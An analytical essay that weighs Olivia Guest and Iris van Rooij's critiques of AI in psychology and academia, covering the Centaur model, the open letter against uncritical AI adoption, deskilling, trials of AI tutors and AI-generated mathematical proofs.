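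Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur relies on its instructions. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the record of choices, or told the model always to answer "J". Centaur then predicted people's original choices less accurately, but in several cases it still did better than the psychologists' models. So some of its success comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. People do show these patterns, but a model can use them without understanding the task.

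The strongest reply to these critics comes from another part of the *Nature* paper. In a task where people compared products using expert ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed. They used these cases to improve the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The result was a short, readable account of how people combine two rules of thumb. Centaur helped the researchers find this explanation, though it was not the explanation itself. This fits the view of AI as a tool for theory building and counts against any suggestion that prediction is useless for explanation.

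### Three traps for psychologists

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, turn their criticisms into advice. They think psychology is especially vulnerable to exaggerated claims about AI, because many psychologists lack training in theory building and reformers have tried to cure the replication crisis with stricter statistical procedures. They describe three traps, which van Rooij and Guest set out in a table in the preprint, simplified here:

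| Trap | Remedy | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Taking AI systems for minds | Treat them as decoys | Dehumanisation and poor research |
| Taking AI systems for theories | Separate prediction from explanation, and tasks from capacities | Pseudo-explanations and exaggerated claims |
| Trying to automate cognitive science | Think slowly and take the limits of computation seriously | Dead ends, pseudoscience and deskilling |

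The advice about theories is the most persuasive, because it holds even if AI systems match people perfectly. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest gave the example of people using tables to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. Van Rooij and Guest add that a task is only a means of studying a capacity. Someone who models how people choose between two gambles has not explained decision-making in general, which also includes choosing a career or a spouse.

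Van Rooij and Guest's case against treating AI systems as minds relies heavily on the Ingenia Theorem. In the preprint, they wrote that decoys "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably, but in the published article they say only that decoys cannot realistically do so across domains. They also accept that AI may predict behaviour on well-defined tasks, so Centaur's scores don't contradict them. A simpler reason not to replace human participants with AI is that researchers would have to check a model's answers to a new question against people's answers before trusting them, which would remove much of the saving.

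Van Rooij and Guest's argument that cognitive science cannot be automated is weaker. It rests partly on a proof that generating theories is intractable, and they say, consistently, that the same limits apply to human scientists. But human scientists do produce useful theories, so the proof cannot show that machines can't produce them. The worry about deskilling doesn't depend on the proof, and should be tested experimentally.

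### Is using AI research misconduct?

Guest and van Rooij (2025), in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, go further and reject five uses of AI:

- replacing human participants with AI products;
- outsourcing programming;
- outsourcing writing;
- outsourcing scientific theorising;
- treating relationships between people and machines, such as therapy or friendship, as equivalent to relationships between people.

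They conclude that "contemporary AI is research misconduct". The Replication Index blog post *Is Using AI in Science Really "Research Misconduct"?* (2025) summarises their argument as a set of analogies: AI systems' false statements resemble fabrication, their recombined text resembles plagiarism, and reliance on secretive companies undermines transparency.

The blogger agrees that uncritical AI use is a problem but says Guest and van Rooij treat all use as uncritical. The post gives several counterexamples, including someone whose second language is English using AI for editing, and a statistical method the blogger found with AI's help and then tested on simulated data. These are enough to refute the verdict as stated. Misconduct is an act by a researcher, usually fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Submitting references that a chatbot invented could qualify if the researcher was reckless,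 but using a program that a chatbot wrote would not if the researcher checked it and reported its use.

The post is also evidence for the other side. Its author wrote it with ChatGPT and reports having read and lightly edited the text, but the published version still includes the chatbot's praise for a draft of the postscript and its offer of "a polished version". This shows how easily a person who believes in critical use can miss something, though it doesn't damage the argument.

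Pennycook, Costello and Rand (2026) take a much more favourable view in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Better Understand Human Intelligence*, published in the same special issue as van Rooij and Guest's paper. They argue that new technology has repeatedly changed how people understand themselves, and that language models have uses in psychology beyond common ones such as sorting interview answers into categories. They had already shown one such use in *Science* in 2024, in a study of about 2,200 Americans. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers in conspiracy theories about the specific evidence they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

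None of the three traps applies to this experiment. The participants were people, the theory was about people, and the chatbot only supplied arguments tailored to each participant, which a printed leaflet could not do. Guest and van Rooij could still object that the product is opaque and that its owner may change or withdraw it, making the study hard to repeat. These are good reasons to prefer open models and to keep transcripts, but not to reject the method.

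Other contributors share some of van Rooij and Guest's concerns but not their conclusions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* (2026), an overview of the issue, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that researchers should look beyond benchmark scores to how systems handle unfamiliar variations of a task. Judith Fan of Stanford University thinks that cognitive scientists have missed a lot by avoiding open-ended tasks such as drawing, but sees generative AI as a way to study them.

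### AI as a relationship

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, proposes to stop judging machines by how closely they resemble people. She defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or other artefact appears to do some of a person's cognitive work. By this definition an abacus, an alarm clock and a chatbot can all be AI. She then sorts the relationships by their effect on people:

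- **Replacement** is neutral: the artefact takes over the work and leaves people's abilities much as they were.
- **Enhancement** is beneficial: people keep their skills or gain new ones.
- **Displacement** is harmful: people lose a skill or never acquire it, and the arrangement often hides the work of others.

A relationship can be of more than one type, and the same artefact can affect people differently. Guest considers a child who recognises numbers and the plus sign but has not learned to add. A calculator gives the child the right answer and removes the need to learn, so this is mostly displacement. An adult who can already add gets a quick answer that is easy to check, and loses little except perhaps long division. Guest calls the adult's case "likely enhancement" in the text but "replacement" in a table, so the line between neutral replacement and beneficial enhancement does not seem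 very clear.

The definition is too broad to identify the systems most people now argue about, but it draws attention to the person using them and to hidden workers, such as those who label training data. Guest is less careful with language models than with calculators. She classifies using them to write essays as displacement, harmful and deskilling, without distinguishing between users. A student who has never learned to build an argument differs from an experienced researcher who wants help with English grammar, much as the child differs from the adult. Guest's own method requires examining each relationship separately before deciding that it is harmful.

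## The case against uncritical AI adoption in universities

Guest worries that machines will do work that students need to do for themselves, and she has taken this worry to the people who run universities. On 27 June 2025 she and 30 other academics addressed the *Open Letter: Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025) to the executive boards of Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. Guest's name comes first and van Rooij's second. The other signatories include computer scientists and AI researchers as well as scholars of education, philosophy and culture. They make five demands:

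- **Resist AI in university software**, including products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple.
- **Ban AI in student assignments**, as universities already ban essay mills.
- **Stop normalising hype** about what the technology can do.
- **Strengthen academic freedom**, so that staff can enforce these principles in their classrooms, in their research and on their work computers.
- **Sustain critical thinking about AI**, free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding creates.

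They also ask universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. Dutch universities do not appear to have replied as a group.

The ban on AI in assignments is the most concrete demand and probably the hardest to carry out. The signatories write that policing cheating is not their role, but someone has to enforce a ban, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes. A cosmologist at Maynooth University in Ireland, who writes the blog telescoper, signed the letter in September 2026 and describes a simpler solution in *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia*. Only supervised work will count towards the cosmologist's students' grades: four in-class tests and a written exam without phones or laptops. Students may still use ChatGPT to check their practice exercises. This approach achieves much of what the signatories want without a general ban, though it suits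 mathematics better than subjects in which students learn by writing long essays.

### Tobacco, petroleum and research funding

Fifteen of the letter's 31 signatories and three other academics developed it into a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*. They released a preprint in September 2025, and the journal *Digital Culture & Education* published the paper in May 2026. Guest, Suarez and colleagues argue in it that universities are accepting the AI industry's reasoning as they once accepted that of the tobacco and petroleum industries. In Radboud University's *‘Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary’*, Guest explained that tobacco companies long cited university research they had subsidised when they claimed that their products were healthy.

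In *We've been here before!*, published on her website, Guest (2026) writes that companies have often lied to sell products, and that there is much to suggest AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us". Most of her historical evidence comes from other authors, whom she quotes at length. In the 1990s Philip Morris began a ten-year "sound science" campaign to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. Annamaria Baba and colleagues used internal documents made available through lawsuits to study the tobacco industry's later attempt to advance the same idea through legislation. Irene van den Berg and colleagues documented how tobacco companies have invested in makers of medical products, including an inhaler for lung patients. These authors wrote about tobacco, and Guest herself adds the claim that the technology industry "is no different".

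The case against tobacco companies was so strong because lawsuits revealed what the companies knew. To show that AI companies knowingly mislead people, Guest would need similar evidence about what their staff believe, and a resemblance between the industries is not such evidence. Petroleum may be the better comparison, since fuel is both useful and harmful. But people now wish that governments had limited the damage earlier, and few wish that universities had refused to use engines, which supports regulation and caution more than refusal.

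The comparison with the tobacco industry works best for research funding. Guest cites Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), who argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology companies use research grants much as tobacco companies did, to look responsible, influence universities and steer researchers' questions. Funding creates an opportunity for bias but does not prove that any particular finding is wrong. Researchers can measure the bias by comparing what funded and independent authors conclude about the same question, as Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did in 1998 for review articles on passive smoking. They found that 29 of 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of 75 by other authors. A similar comparison for research on AI in education would test Guest's suspicion directly.

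Guest and colleagues also present refusing AI as a matter of academic freedom. In the abstract of their preprint, reproduced by the news site beSpacific, they complain that Microsoft Office now comes with chatbots that nobody at the university asked for, and that universities do not treat rejecting AI as a valid position. There seems to be little reason to make a lecturer use a chatbot. But academic freedom supports this right to refuse better than it supports a general ban on AI in student assignments, because it also protects lecturers who want to teach with chatbots, and the ban would restrict them.

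### Vague words and industry frames

Guest and colleagues argue that phrases such as "generative AI" impede scholarly discussion because people use them to dazzle and to avoid scrutiny. Such phrases are vague. Statisticians call a model generative if it describes how data arise, which includes a bell curve fitted to people's heights, while in everyday use "generative AI" means chatbots and image generators. A university asking whether it should "use AI" may mean spelling checkers, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, or ChatGPT, and the answer could differ for each.

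Guest and her colleagues go too far in saying that terms such as "generative model" dazzle "by design", since researchers used that term in a technical sense long before companies sold chatbots. The letter also has some of the vagueness they criticise. Its signatories name chatbots and large language models as examples of "AI", but their proposed ban leaves unclear whether a student may use automatic translation or a grammar checker.

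They then reject several assumptions that they attribute to the industry, including that universities must embrace the future. In the press release, they reply that universities are not tech companies and should not follow industry trends uncritically. Universities can decline to buy a product, but they cannot decide whether their graduates' employers will use it, which matters for degrees that prepare students for a profession.

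Guest and colleagues also deny that the present enthusiasm for AI is unique. *70 years of AI hype* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, picks out old quotations in the preprint that still sound current, including a complaint from 1985 that the culture of AI is "imperialist". Decades of failed promises are a good reason to doubt new ones from the same field, but they are poor evidence about what a current system can do, which anyone with access to it can test.

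Their objection to anthropomorphism and circular reasoning applies, for example, when someone says that a program "understands" a text because its summary reads like a person's, and then uses that understanding to explain why the summary is good. The explanation adds nothing, because the understanding was inferred from the quality of the summary. However, a researcher can count the errors in a summary without claiming that the program understands anything, so the objection does not apply to many claims about performance.

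Guest and colleagues reject the idea that all students are cheating or need AI. Guest said in the press release that studies show students are not lazy, and that large numbers would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools at universities. If she is right, a ban could help those students, since some who would rather write an essay unaided may turn to a chatbot because classmates are getting better grades with one.

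### Deskilling

For most teachers, the loss of skills is the main argument against uncritical AI adoption. Guest said that students who learn through automation, without learning how and why things work, "won't be able to solve problems when something actually breaks", which she expects to happen often.

The letter's reading list includes a classic source for this worry, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the hardest part, taking over when something goes wrong, with less practice than before. Guest also quotes Valentina Ponomareva, who trained as a Soviet cosmonaut and wrote that cosmonauts who only monitor their equipment would probably handle an emergency badly.

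Better AI does not remove this problem and may make it worse, because people get less practice at taking over from a system that rarely fails. But the argument applies only to skills that people will still need. It is strong for judging whether reasoning is sound, because students need that skill to check a chatbot's answer, and weaker for formatting a bibliography.

### Guest on hype, AGI and existential risk

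On her page *Critical AI*, Guest quotes a blog post she wrote with van Rooij, Barbara Müller and Marcela Suarez. They attribute the idea that human-like systems are "a sensible or possible goal" to circular reasoning and anthropomorphism. This goes further than the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns only what engineers can do in practice.

Other well-known lines on Guest's pages are quotations. *Critical AI* opens with Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to *originate* any thing". In *We've been here before!*, Guest quotes Brian Bloomfield, who wrote in 1987 about public myths that credit computers with intelligence. She evidently approves of both passages, but neither author was writing about anything like current systems.

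Guest has said little in public about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. She talks mostly about harms that she thinks have already begun. In *Hollowed, with Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and Andrea Reyes Elizondo* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Data Fix, the three guests discuss the risk that AI adoption will hollow out institutions and then society at large. Guest and van Rooij had used the same image in an October 2025 opinion piece, *AI Is Hollowing Out Higher Education*. Her view of AGI does not imply that she dismisses existential risk, because a system might be dangerous without resembling a human mind.

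### Teaching critical AI literacy

Guest and her colleagues also teach people how to judge claims about AI. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)* describes a project with a team from AI, computer science, cognitive science, political science and the humanities. On her website, Guest defines critical AI literacy as the knowledge people need to take an expert's critical perspective, for example to tell hype from genuine results in theoretical computer science. Her practical goals are to protect staff and students from deskilling and to return control of computing infrastructure to universities.

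The project's courses cover what "AI" means, the history of the field, the foundations of computing, and psychological, social and environmental harms. Its members are also developing materials for schoolchildren, teachers, school leaders and board members, according to Radboud University. The project uses cases such as the Dutch welfare fraud scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them from minorities, of fraud.

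In *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*, Guest, Suarez and van Rooij (2025) divide this knowledge into five overlapping dimensions: conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respect for expertise, and slow science. Conceptual clarity draws heavily on Guest's work on modelling, and decoloniality continues the argument she and Birhane made about whom the computational sciences serve.

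Radboud University's June 2026 summer school in Nijmegen, *Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming*, offered 30 places at €925 each to anyone working or studying in the public sector, with no previous knowledge required. Participants would learn the different meanings of "AI", how cognitive science can help people resist hype, and how to recognise pseudoscientific claims. They would also study the labour behind AI systems and the environmental damage these systems cause, and do a group project on resisting AI in a particular setting.

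The conceptual and technical parts would be useful to anyone, including people who go on to adopt AI. The group project is more like training for a campaign. The organisers speak of "reclaiming" AI as well as resisting it, but a participant who examined a tool and concluded that a hospital should buy it might not have completed the assignment.

### Critical use and the power to shape AI

Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who runs the Replication Index blog, raises the same objection to the position paper as to the charge of research misconduct, that its authors treat all use as uncritical. In Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), he again defends editing by authors who, like Schimmack, learned English as a second language, and he gives three other examples of critical use:

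- asking a chatbot about the assumptions of a statistical method in order to learn it faster;
- having students question a chatbot about conflicting theories;
- getting a plain summary of a difficult text before reading the original.

Guest and colleagues do not appear to have answered him, but *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies* suggests where they would disagree. It asserts that AI must not drive change in education or research, "even positive change", and that shared values and goals must guide academics instead. On this view, listing AI's benefits is not enough to show that universities should adopt it.

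This principle makes sense as a rule that a university should work out what its students need to learn before it buys software. It is much less convincing as a reason to refuse a tool that serves goals academics already have. Academics wanted reviewers to judge a paper by its ideas rather than its grammar long before chatbots existed, and Schimmack's use of AI helps with that. But his examples describe what a motivated person can do with a chatbot, whereas Guest is worried about what most students will do with one shortly before a deadline, which only experiments can settle.

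University associations mostly want to shape AI use rather than refuse it. The Guild, an association of European research universities, takes this position in *AI challenges universities at their core* (17 November 2026). It wants every subject to include critical use of AI in its learning outcomes. It also asks the European Union to support AI infrastructure that can compete with the leading global models, so that universities do not become more dependent on commercial providers. The International Association of Universities, in *The Value of Universities in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise announced a conference on strategies for "responsible AI adoption".

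The Guild and Guest both want universities to depend less on technology companies, but they differ over whether a publicly supported model would solve the problem. Such a model could be open to inspection and free of advertising, which would meet several of Guest's objections to commercial products. It would do nothing about deskilling, because a student can have a public chatbot write an essay as easily as a private one.

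### Does AI hinder learning?

The open letter states as fact that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". The results of three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, are more mixed.

Google DeepMind reported the best result in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Teachers led their classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong gained most.

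In August, Oreopoulos and Low reported in *One Click Away* on 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October), Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

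The trial by Liu and colleagues is the only one of the three set in a university, and it supports Guest. The most favourable trial came from the company that makes the tutor. This is the kind of conflict of interest Guest warns about, although random assignment makes it harder for a company to produce the result it wants. The trials also differ in the students' age, the country and the teachers' role, so comparing them does not show which difference matters.

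An earlier experiment, reported in Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), isolates one likely cause. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints designed with teachers' help, instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well as those without AI in the exam. This is good evidence for Guest's account of deskilling, but also for Schimmack's distinction between kinds of use, because it shows that the letter's claim is true of only some ways of using AI.

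### Can AI do academic work?

In Radboud's September 2025 press release, the researchers said that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work", where "qualitative" seems to mean "of good quality". Guest repeats the sentence on her website, but results from late 2026 show that it is false.

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to the three researchers, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal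 human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in the theory of algorithms. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed no method could lower the exponent, but a new method lowers it to 1.9992. Even for a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the steps, so the result matters only for theory. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

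Finding the main idea of a theorem that experts have sought for decades is academic work, even though, as Guest could reply, people also did academic work by checking both proofs and making them readable. The tendency of chatbots to invent references doesn't make the statement true either, because a system can be unreliable at one task and outstanding at another.

Guest's concern about understanding has held up much better, and people who use AI in their research now share it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Under the committee's experimental rules, nobody may submit more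 than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The limit would suit an advocate of slow science, but the committee lets authors and reviewers use AI, and it asks authors to show that they understand the result, however they found it.
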